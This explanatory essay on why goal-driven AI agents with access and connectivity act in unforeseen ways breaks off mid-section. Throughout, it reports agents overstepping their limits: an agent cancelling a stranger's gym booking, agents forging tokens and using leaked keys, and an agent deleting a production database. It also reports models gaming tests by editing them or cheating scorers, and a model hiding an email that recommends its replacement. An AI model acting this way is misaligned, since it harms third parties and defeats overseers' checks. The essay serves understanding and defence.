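# Why automated systems with a goal, access and connections act in ways their designers did not foresee

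## The claim and its three conditions

An automated system is a machine or program that brings about a result without a person choosing each step. Examples include autopilots, trading programs and software assistants that book appointments. A long-standing argument holds that if such a system has a goal, access to things it can change and connections to other systems, it will sooner or later do something its designers did not foresee. Support for the argument comes partly from the study of industrial accidents and partly from computing, where programs that learn from data have taken over work that people used to program line by line.

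One small example comes from a gym in Australia in April 2026. Andrew Bird, who runs an AI document company, wanted a place in a pilates class that often filled up, and he gave the task of booking it to an AI agent. According to his account in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, he used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks and takes instructions over WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent told him it had booked him into classes months ahead, against the system's normal rules. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, so he asked whether the agent could move him up.

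The agent had already acted by the time it answered Bird. The booking system's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the agent's message from the original ABC News story. In it, the agent said that it had tried cancelling the first person on the list, that the cancellation had worked, and that Bird was now third. Bird asked the agent to undo this. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes its reply, "Bad news – I can't add them back". The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*. Bird then had the agent write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

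Bird is the only source for all of this. Many readers doubted him because he sells AI products, and he has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined a BBC interview. Retellings also differ. IBTimes UK put him in first place at the end, but removing one person ahead of him would only have moved him from fourth to third. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse to do this sort of thing. The case therefore can't show how often agents behave this way, but it is small enough to show each condition of the argument separately.

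The goal, meaning the result a system has to bring about, was a higher place in the queue. Access means everything a system can read or change, whether or not anyone meant it to. Here the unintended access mattered most, because the gym's website showed members limits that the underlying software did not enforce. Connectivity means the links through which one system's actions affect other systems, and through those links a message typed on a phone led to a stranger losing their place. The stranger would have kept the booking if any one of the three conditions had been missing. Without Bird's question, the agent would have had no reason to touch the queue. A proper check in the API would have stopped the cancellation. A chatbot with no link to the booking system could only have described the idea.

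Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio divided the case in nearly the same way for Information Age. He called the user's goal the trigger and the missing check the vulnerability, but his third part was the AI's autonomy, which he called the accelerant.

### What an AI agent is

A large language model predicts what text should come next, given the text so far. On its own it produces answers and nothing else. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and tools, which chooses its own steps and acts on what it observes. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* describes the arrangement in outline, and in practice it is a loop:

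1. A person states a goal in words. A surrounding program, the harness (OpenClaw is one), passes it to the model along with a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code.
2. The model writes out an action: which tool to use, and with what inputs.
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The result comes back as text and joins what the model has in front of it.
5. The model chooses the next action in the light of that result, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it.

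In one turn of the loop at the gym, the agent sent a cancellation request and received confirmation that the server had accepted it. Bird saw only his own question and the final report. That is normal, since the point of an agent is that the user can walk away. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that you can have a shower or go to sleep while it works.

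Loris Degioanni, who founded the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left. Bird had left a large one. "Can you move me up?" may be a request for information or an order, and he gave no hint of which means were acceptable. (Any move up a queue costs somebody a place, so he can hardly have expected it to cost nobody anything. Deleting a person from the list is another matter.)

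### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the claim looks like this.

1. *Goal.* The system selects actions because they serve its goal, and the goal as stated leaves out part of what its designers care about.
2. *Access.* The system can take more actions than its designers have examined.
3. *Connectivity.* What an action brings about depends partly on other systems, which the designers do not control or fully know, and which change.
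4. *Chance.* It follows that in any one run there is some chance, possibly tiny, that the system does something its designers did not expect.
5. *Repetition.* The system runs many times, and the chance does not dwindle to nothing as the runs add up.
6. *Conclusion.* Sooner or later the system does something its designers did not foresee.

The conclusion that there is "some chance" of a surprise depends on the premise that the system has a goal. Without that premise, designers could leave thousands of possible actions unexamined and still get no surprises, because the system might only ever take the ones they did examine. A system that selects actions by their results will take an unexamined action whenever that action gives the best result, and this becomes more likely as the system can reach more actions.

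Each premise can be false of a particular system. The premise about access is false of a lift controller in a six-storey building, which has a goal but can do little except move a car and work the doors. Engineers can go through its states one by one, so the conclusion does not follow for that system. The premise about connectivity, which draws heavily on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, barely applies to a machine with no links to anything. The premise about repetition is false of a system whose owners retire it after a dozen runs or repair faults faster than new ones appear.

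The conclusion gives no date for the unforeseen act, so "sooner or later" might mean this afternoon or after ten thousand years of operation. It also leaves open whether the act does any harm.

The six steps do not assume malice or consciousness either, so the objection that machines have no will of their own does not count against the argument. A system that selects actions by whether they serve a goal needs no feelings about the people they affect. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) covers a run of cases, including the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that this was essentially no different from a chess program beating him at chess. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said that agents go wrong for various reasons, but that sentience is not one of them.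 One reason he gave is that developers train the underlying models to follow a user's instructions, which can conflict with other expectations, such as not breaking into computers. Bird himself wrote that the bot had been helpful.

### Unforeseen, unforeseeable, unwanted, forbidden

People use these words almost interchangeably when an agent misbehaves, and the argument only concerns the first.

An act is *unforeseen* if the designers did not expect it when they built or deployed the system. This depends on which designers are meant, because one may expect an act that surprises another. In the gym case, the designers include Anthropic, which trained the model; Steinberger, who wrote the harness; the supplier of the booking software, which designed the system at the other end; and Bird, who completed the design by setting up the agent and giving it the job.

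*Unforeseeable* is a much stronger word than *unforeseen*. It means that nobody could have expected the act, given what people knew at the time and a reasonable amount of effort. The cancellation was foreseeable, because a tester at the software company could have found the flaw by trying to cancel somebody else's booking. The argument requires only that the act was unforeseen, and people who confuse the two words make an ordinary oversight seem unavoidable.

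Whether an act is *unwanted* depends on what people would have preferred. Bird did not want a stranger thrown off the list, and he said so at once. But plenty of unforeseen behaviour is welcome. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after working through 650 failed ideas. People who set a machine to such a problem don't know in advance which idea will work. Unwanted behaviour can also be foreseen. Live Science reported that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found problems with the model keeping within the scope of a task. If OpenAI had released the model and it had later strayed in that way, the behaviour would have been unwanted but foreseen.

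An action is *forbidden* if it is against a rule, and whether the gym cancellation was forbidden depends on whose rule is applied. The software permitted it, but the gym clearly did not intend members to cancel one another's places. Bird had given no instruction either way, as far as the published accounts show. The day after the story broke, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, described an action that the user "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD, 2026). The criminal law is even less clear. IBTimes UK listed three federal offences that might apply, all of which require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Bird had asked about a place in a class, and if anything had detected the missing check before the cancellation, it was the program. The outlet found no report of charges.

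### Foreseeing the kind and foreseeing the act

Schneier, a security specialist who lectures at Harvard, had used this sort of case as a hypothetical in his talks before it happened. ASD pointed out that its guidance on AI agents already warned of specification gaming, its name for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user meant. So people had foreseen this kind of behaviour, but no one had foreseen that this agent would cancel the booking of the person at the top of this list.

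If the conclusion is about particular acts, it is close to certain but almost trivial, since chess programs routinely make moves their programmers did not predict, without causing concern. If it is about kinds of act, it would be alarming, because it would mean that a system will sooner or later do something of a sort its designers never thought of. The six steps give that reading much less support. A system with wide access has too many possible acts for its designers to examine them all, but those acts may fall into a fairly short list of kinds. An agent could surprise its owner a thousand times with acts of a single kind, such as using access that was left open. Each published incident also adds to the kinds that other designers know about, so the number nobody has thought of ought to shrink, at least until a new sort of system comes along.

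The difference matters because a precaution works against a whole kind of act. For example, a check that each cancellation comes from the person who made the booking stops every cancellation of a stranger's place. Whoever writes the check does not need to guess which member, class or agent will be involved, so failing to foresee the particular act does no harm.

A predicted kind of surprise can be too broad to act on. Schneier's summary was that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability in anything. If Bird had read that in March, he could have kept his agent away from the gym's system altogether, but neither he nor the software's supplier would have learned what the vulnerability was. Foresight starts to be useful when it is specific enough for somebody to know what to secure, and the surprises worth arguing about are those at that level of detail.

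### Where the argument comes from

The general idea is older than computers. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which examined why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody intended. He gave five causes. People act in ignorance, or they make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. Some want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider other consequences, and some hold values that keep them from considering those consequences. Lastly, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are necessarily bad. He was writing about people and institutions, but ignorance of what an action will set off is an earlier form of the premise about connectivity, and preoccupation with the immediate result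 describes an agent with a narrow goal fairly well.

The case against applying any of this to machines goes back further, to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing discussed the remark in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He took one version of it to be that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him frequently, because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect or had done it in a hurry. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind which knows a fact also knows all of its consequences. On his account, a machine can do only what people order and still surprise them, because they have not worked out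 everything that follows from their orders.

Ten years later the dispute moved to the journal *Science*. In May 1960 it published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Beneath the title, Wiener (1960) wrote that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". His example was a machine that plays war games. If the rules for winning do not match what a country wants, he argued, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival (passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*). He compared this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water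 until the boy nearly drowns.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in September. He thought Wiener was talking about magic. A machine is not a genie and has no will, he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He had not changed his mind years later, when he commented in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on an earlier paper of Wiener's. He called that paper on the whole "a level-headed assessment", in contrast with some of Wiener's later papers, and gave the 1960 article as an example of the later ones.

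Samuel and Wiener disagreed about less than it seems, because Samuel's claim was about where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener's was about whether the programmer can predict it. Samuel allowed that a machine may show "subsidiary" intentions, which it derives from the programmer's own by following the programmer's rules. Cancelling a stranger's booking fits that description, since it was a step towards what Bird had asked for. The step came from his own question, but that did not help him predict it. Samuel's answer also depends on the programmer having specified the rules by which one intention leads to the next, which was a fair description of most software in 1960 but is a poor one of a language model.

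## How a goal leads to actions nobody considered

When people give a machine a goal, they specify a result and leave the machine to find the means. This is useful when they don't know the best means, since otherwise they could program it directly. The machine generates possible actions, scores each one by how well it serves the goal, and keeps the best. Only what is included in the goal affects the score, so if an action reaches the result slightly sooner by wrecking something the goal omits, it scores slightly higher and the machine keeps it.

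Designers leave some things out of a system's goal because they are hard to measure, and others because no earlier machine could affect them, so nobody thought to include them. Most systems therefore run on a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want. For example, a company that wants satisfied viewers on its video site may count the minutes they spend watching.

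Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of the problem in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. He wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution.

The values become extreme because the goal gives no weight to whatever it leaves out. A route planner that minimises driving time will send lorries past a primary school to save even one second, because its goal doesn't specify how much extra driving time a quiet street is worth. Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because a variable that doesn't affect driving time stays roughly where it was.

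### When an omission is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission from a goal does serious damage. In their model, a human has preferences but only a robot can change the world, and the robot knows only the preferences that the human writes down. A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, and the human's utility *U* rises with each of them. The robot receives a proxy for *U* that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

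A constraint limits which states of the world are possible. Raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows, so past a certain point, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot moves the world through possible states to raise the proxy as high as possible.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would loosen the constraint and let the robot raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not yet have settled.

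Hitting the floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be quite tolerable. The main theorem concerns the cases where it is not. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low. Pushing any incomplete proxy to its limit will take the human below *u* if two conditions hold:

- The states that are both possible and worth at least *u* form a compact set, which means a set that is closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*.
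- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor.

The result holds whichever attributes the human picks and whatever algorithm the robot runs. If the set is not compact for some utility level *u*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that the robot could push to its limit without keeping utility below *u*. They also prove that, given some technical conditions, the set is compact if there are diminishing returns, meaning that each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it takes, as the human gets more of it.

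### Twelve units, three uses

In a small example, a system divides 12 units of a resource among three things. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a thing adds less than the one before. The even split is best, with a value of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. But the system has a proxy objective that counts only the first two things, and it can move units out of the third.

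| Split | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 4.86 | 5.31 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises at every step, so anyone watching only the proxy sees steady progress. Most of the damage comes late. Moving the first two units lowers true value by about 0.11 and raises the proxy by 0.47, but moving the last fifth of a unit lowers true value by about 0.41 and raises the proxy by only 0.04. A weak optimiser that stopped at the second row would do little harm, but a thorough one destroys all the true value.

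True value stops falling at 4.90 because the third thing can't fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted thing that can get worse than that, such as a debt or somebody's health. The result also depends on the starting point. If all 12 units had begun in the third use, true value would have started at about 3.46, and the same crude proxy would have raised it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the proxy because those are easier to measure. Overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two attributes they choose.

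The theorem assumes that the human sets the goal once and never revises it, that the robot never stops, and that everything the human cares about competes under one constraint. These are strong assumptions, since real owners do revise goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a human who keeps updating the proxy can make steady gains for some time, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. The theorem also shows which attributes will suffer but not which actions the robot will take, and it is usually the actions that surprise designers.

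### The evolved radio

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, researchers in Britain, published a case in which the only surprise was how the system pursued its goal. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, and used an evolutionary search to find one. A computer connected transistors through programmable switches, measured the output, kept the wirings that scored best, varied them and measured again.

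Bird and Layzell set out to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, but some of the circuits that scored well did not oscillate. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks of the circuit board acting as an aerial, and amplified them. The score depended on the output, regardless of where the signal came from. These circuits would not have worked in a room without the computers.

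Another evolved program exploited its simulator. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) retells a case that Robert Feldt reported in 1998, in which an evolutionary search had to find a way to land aircraft. The search produced a force so large that the number overflowed, so the simulator recorded it as zero and gave the landing a perfect score.

Neither search involved any understanding of what a radio or an aircraft is. Measurements of language models are a good way to test whether such unforeseen results occur only in machines that don't understand what people want.

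### AI models that game tests

Most of the measurements come from programming, where scores are easy to compute. Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer. A model whose goal is to pass the tests can write correct code, or it can find some other way to make the tests pass. The second course is the specification gaming that Australia's cyber security agency warned about, and researchers also call it reward hacking. (A specification is the statement of what a system should and should not do.)

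Clever code is often hard to tell from cheating. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions, so that no honest solution could pass. In one task, which asks for a function that counts certain numbers between 10 and 20, the right answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and, if a test was wrong, stop and explain why. A model could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the ideal score was 0%.

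Researchers altered the tests for a set of coding tasks so that models could pass only by cheating. On 349 tasks drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value had been changed and 54% of the time when an added test contradicted another. On 103 shorter, self-contained puzzles with one changed value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests. GPT-5 once wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so that two incompatible checks both succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how often it had run and gave a different answer the second time. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones.

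These percentages describe tasks that the researchers built to be impossible, so they don't show how often a model cheats in ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested models on tasks that can be solved honestly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks and about 30% on a set of AI research problems. On one of those problems, o3 eventually did so in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research problems because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get around and may have prompted it to cheat.

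There is less evidence from outside programming, but it supports the same conclusion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, most of which did not involve writing code. In one, a sales agent misses its quota unless it records a sale that doesn't count, such as a colleague's. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant. To control for a general tendency to hide emails, the researchers compared how often a model hid that message with how often it hid a similar one about replacing a different tool. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often. In four pairs of models, extra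 training in reasoning raised the rate by between 32% and 170%.

By the summer of 2026 gaming had become common enough to spoil the measurements themselves. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks, and METR used them to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the outcome. If METR counted the cheating runs as failures, the answer was 11.3 hours. If METR counted them as successes, it was more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its own test. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post,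 so the company did at least let an awkward finding through.)

### Which gate of the zoo

In the autumn of 2026, a group of researchers called Swarmchasers found AI agents doing something similar on the open internet. The agents ran on the cloud of the Chinese technology company Tencent. A typical agent had to find out which entrance of Chengdu Zoo most people use, according to Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba.

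Amap blocks automated visitors. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026) explains that the site's defences expect the cookies and tokens that a normal browser supplies, and that the agents' harness sent requests without them. The agents then looked for other routes. They packed their own code into web addresses and submitted these to urlquery.net, a public security scanner, so that its browser would run the code. They tried to forge Alibaba's security tokens, went through Baidu's translation service, and used access keys that other companies had left in public code. They also sent 57 requests to four pre-production hosts, the machines on which a company tests software before release.

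Very little of this worked. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* counts 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October, most of which failed or returned a login screen or a blank page. Swarmchasers found no sign that the pre-production hosts had answered or that any agent had broken through Amap's main defences. One leaked key did return real data about places. The agents also got some figures on zoo entrances, mostly through a service that keeps old copies of web pages. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* gives their findings for Chengdu, where 71% of visitors use the north gate, 23% the east gate and 6% the southeast gate.

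Tencent confirmed that the agents were its own and said it was using them to evaluate other companies' models. It said the browsing was unintended and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. Swarmchasers had meanwhile managed to question some of the agents, which replied that they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. Thorbecke concluded in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* that AI systems "might just need a goal", rather than bad motives, to cause chaos.

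The agents' replies are weak evidence for that. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that several of the same agents also claimed to be Claude, which the researchers thought unlikely after analysing their writing. The agents' actions are better evidence, since every workaround on the list was a way to get the same figure.

The task closely resembles one of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. Only Amap displayed the figure, Amap refused the agents' requests, and the goal did not mention Amap's wishes. OpenAI's evaluation before the Hugging Face attack also contained impossible tasks. Agents outside Tencent's fleet have behaved similarly. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) describes a September investigation by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, into agents doing routine look-ups. Some of them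 tried to exploit security flaws at three public data providers, including a university's digital library. Transluce saw none of these attempts succeed, but the public records were incomplete.

### Subgoals that many goals share

Nobody told the agents to collect other companies' access keys. They did so because a key would help with the zoo, as it would have with a hospital or a train timetable. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued more generally that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources, their own continued operation and protection against changes to their goals, because these help with nearly anything.

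Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). Their reasoning can be illustrated with an agent choosing between two doors. The left door leads to one final outcome, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three others. If each of the four outcomes is given a random score, the best one lies behind the right door three times out of four, so an agent that maximises its score usually goes right, whatever the scores measure. If the left door stands for being switched off and the right door for carrying on with options open, an agent would carry on under most goals. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for environments with suitable symmetries. Their theorems assume optimal agents and treat goals as if drawn at random, whereas developers train imperfect systems towards goals they have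 chosen.

A system may also pursue a means because its proxy objective rewards the means directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple model in which an agent can reach a valuable final goal by way of an intermediate one. After each visit to the final goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the final goal is worth 100 points and the delay lasts 1,000 steps, so that success yields about 0.1 points a step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent at the intermediate goal, the agent scores highest on the proxy by staying there forever. Similarly, a small bonus for holding money could produce a system that never spends any.

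The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the general argument supports as much as people have claimed. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), he used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. The last bias matches the example of the fork in the corridor. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself, which are also on the usual lists. He thinks the biases he did find give at best weak support to the prediction that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe.

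Gallow's objection is strong against predictions about machines whose goals nobody knows, but it matters much less for an agent with a known task and a barrier in its way. The agents on Tencent's cloud went after keys because keys were useful in that situation, which would be true even if most goals in most worlds gave no reason to collect anything. The premise about goals in the six-step argument requires only that an agent's particular task and situation give it a reason to collect something.

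### Can a model work out what people mean?

One objection to the problem Russell described is that it no longer applies to models that can infer the unstated part of a goal. The oldest stories about badly stated goals depend on a servant who takes orders literally. King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and starves. A language model trained on the story can infer that a man who wants gold also wants to eat. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the Swarmchasers, gave a modern example in Thorbecke's column, which Mint also carried: if she asks an agent for her bank balance and forgets to give it her login details, it should not hack into the bank. Any current model could state that limit.

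Inference fixes a good deal, and even an inaccurate guess helps. In the example with 12 units, suppose the system guesses that the third thing matters but gives it only half its proper weight. Its best split is then about 5.3, 5.3 and 1.3, which has a true value of 5.77 and removes about four-fifths of the loss from ignoring the third thing. A system that understands ordinary life will have some rough weight for most things people care about, whereas the evolved circuit had none for anything outside its score.

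A model may act against what people want even when it can identify what they want. After o3 produced one of its plans for cheating, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no 10 times out of 10. METR also added instructions to one task to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat. This made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

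METR notes that the model may have recognized that the story was contrived, or taken the tasks for a game in which unorthodox solutions are welcome. But people who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who did anything comparable. Better understanding does not seem to have solved the problem either, since GPT-5.6 Sol came out a year after that report and had the highest detected rate of all.

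Instructions worked far better in some other experiments. On one set of Zhong and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose wording and 1% with the strictest. The strict wording included an instruction to stop and explain if a test was wrong, which gave GPT-5 an acceptable alternative to passing. Other measures that reduced cheating also offered an alternative. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with strict wording alone, but only 9% when it also had a command to end the run and call for a human. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip a task they couldn't do, and in a data-entry job the share that invented an answer fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week student project, fits this pattern less well. It found that clearer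 instructions did nothing to stop o3, while an instruction with more detail about the situation cut cheating from 10 runs in 10 to 3.

It seems likely, then, that a model often games a task because the goal as stated leaves it no honest way to finish. If so, adding one is a simple partial remedy, although it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with OpenAI's models, and a designer must first realise that the task might be impossible. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe a similar limit on their most effective instructions, which named the exact exploit to avoid. They could name it because they had built it into the task. They expect such instructions to achieve less in real use, where nobody has a list of the exploits.

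It also matters whose wishes the model infers. Andrew Bird did not want a stranger thrown off the waiting list, and an agent that had guessed this would have left the queue alone. The zoo is a harder case. Tencent's evaluators wanted to know how well some models could find things out, and a model that guessed this might reasonably have concluded that they wanted it to persist. The people who did not want the agents there worked for Alibaba, which had no part in writing the goal.

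## What access adds to what a system can do

An automated system's attempts only matter if it can reach something that responds. Most of what Tencent's agents tried at Amap failed, but one leaked key worked. The agents had the same goal in both cases, so the difference was their access.

### Meant, permitted and able

A system is *meant* to do the job its designers and users have in mind. It is *permitted* to do whatever the rules allow, whether a rule is a law, a company policy or a sentence someone types to an agent. What it is *able* to do depends only on the software, machines and passwords it can reach. Unforeseen acts come from differences between these three.

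A system may have permission to do things nobody intended. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Its job included setting prices and ordering stock. Customers talked it into cutting prices to zero, giving goods away and buying a live fish, and the business went broke.

A system may also be able to do things that nobody permits. Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 repositories (online stores of program code) after their owners had deleted them or made them private, because it could still reach cached copies.

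Sometimes people also want a result that the system can't reach by any permitted means, as with the figures on zoo entrances. An agent without the access it needs may then use access that nobody meant it to have.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose an agent has 10 tools and takes five steps, using one tool at each step. It could use its tools in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 different sequences. With 20 tools, there are 3.2 million sequences, so doubling the tools multiplies the possibilities by 32. Doubling the steps as well has an even larger effect, raising the number to about 10 trillion. A tester who checked one sequence every second would need a little over a day for the first agent, 37 days for the second and more than 300,000 years for the third.

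These figures leave out the inputs to each tool. A tool for sending email can send any text to any address, and a tool for running code can do nearly anything a programmer could write code to do. But most of the sequences are pointless, and many have the same result.

Designers can also reason about each tool separately, which works better than trying sequences one by one. If no tool can delete a file, no sequence of those tools can delete one either. This method fails when the harm comes from a combination. For example, a bank might check that each transfer is no more than $1,000. Two transfers of $1,000 would both pass, but together they move $2,000. Bankers call this structuring, and they have to look at several transfers together to catch it.

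### Access that leads to more access

An agent can often gain new access while it works. Suppose a designer gives an agent a folder of 200 documents. One document contains the password to the company's file server, and a script on that server contains a key to the customer database. The agent can now reach the server and the database, although the designer gave it access only to the folder.

To find out everything an agent can reach, the designer would have to list the access it starts with, add whatever that access unlocks, and repeat until the list stops growing. The list tends to grow in jumps, because a single password can open a whole network. A designer who has checked 199 of an agent's 200 documents may still have missed most of its access, because the last document could contain such a password.

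OpenAI has described a chain of this kind during tests of its models by the security company Irregular. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a target set up for the purpose. Irregular had mistakenly connected the testing environment to the internet, and the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model mistook the real site for part of the exercise and broke in through what seems to have been a basic security flaw. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site. According to OpenAI, none of this required a sophisticated escape.

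Credentials can also give more access than their labels suggest. Wang and colleagues include the case of PocketOS, a company whose coding agent was doing routine work on a test system. The agent used a token, a key for programs, that the company held for managing its web domains. The token also permitted deleting live data, and in about nine seconds the agent deleted the production database and every backup stored with it.

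### Borrowed authority

A program can also misuse access that it legitimately holds. "The Confused Deputy", a 1988 paper by the computer scientist Norman Hardy, gives the standard example. It describes a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, on a computer that many customers shared.

The compiler kept statistics about its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write files in a system directory. That directory also held the customers' billing file. Customers could have the compiler write debugging information to a file they named, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

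The customer could not have accessed that file directly. The compiler had access, but only for its own purposes. Hardy called the compiler a deputy because it acted for two parties at once. Every part of the system worked as designed, but the compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system whose authority it was using for a particular write.

An AI agent is in the same position whenever it uses one person's authority to act on another person's words. In one incident that Wang and colleagues studied, a financial company used an agent to reconcile its accounts. An outsider sent it a request worded like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records, which it was entitled to read but the outsider was not. Hardy's compiler could distinguish a file name from an instruction, but a language model receives its owner's orders, a stranger's message and the contents of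 a document as one run of text, and has to work out which parts to obey.

### The same request with and without tools

A model that refuses a bad request in conversation may not refuse it once it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. (An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible.) The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned structuring, which is splitting a larger transfer into smaller ones to get around a limit.

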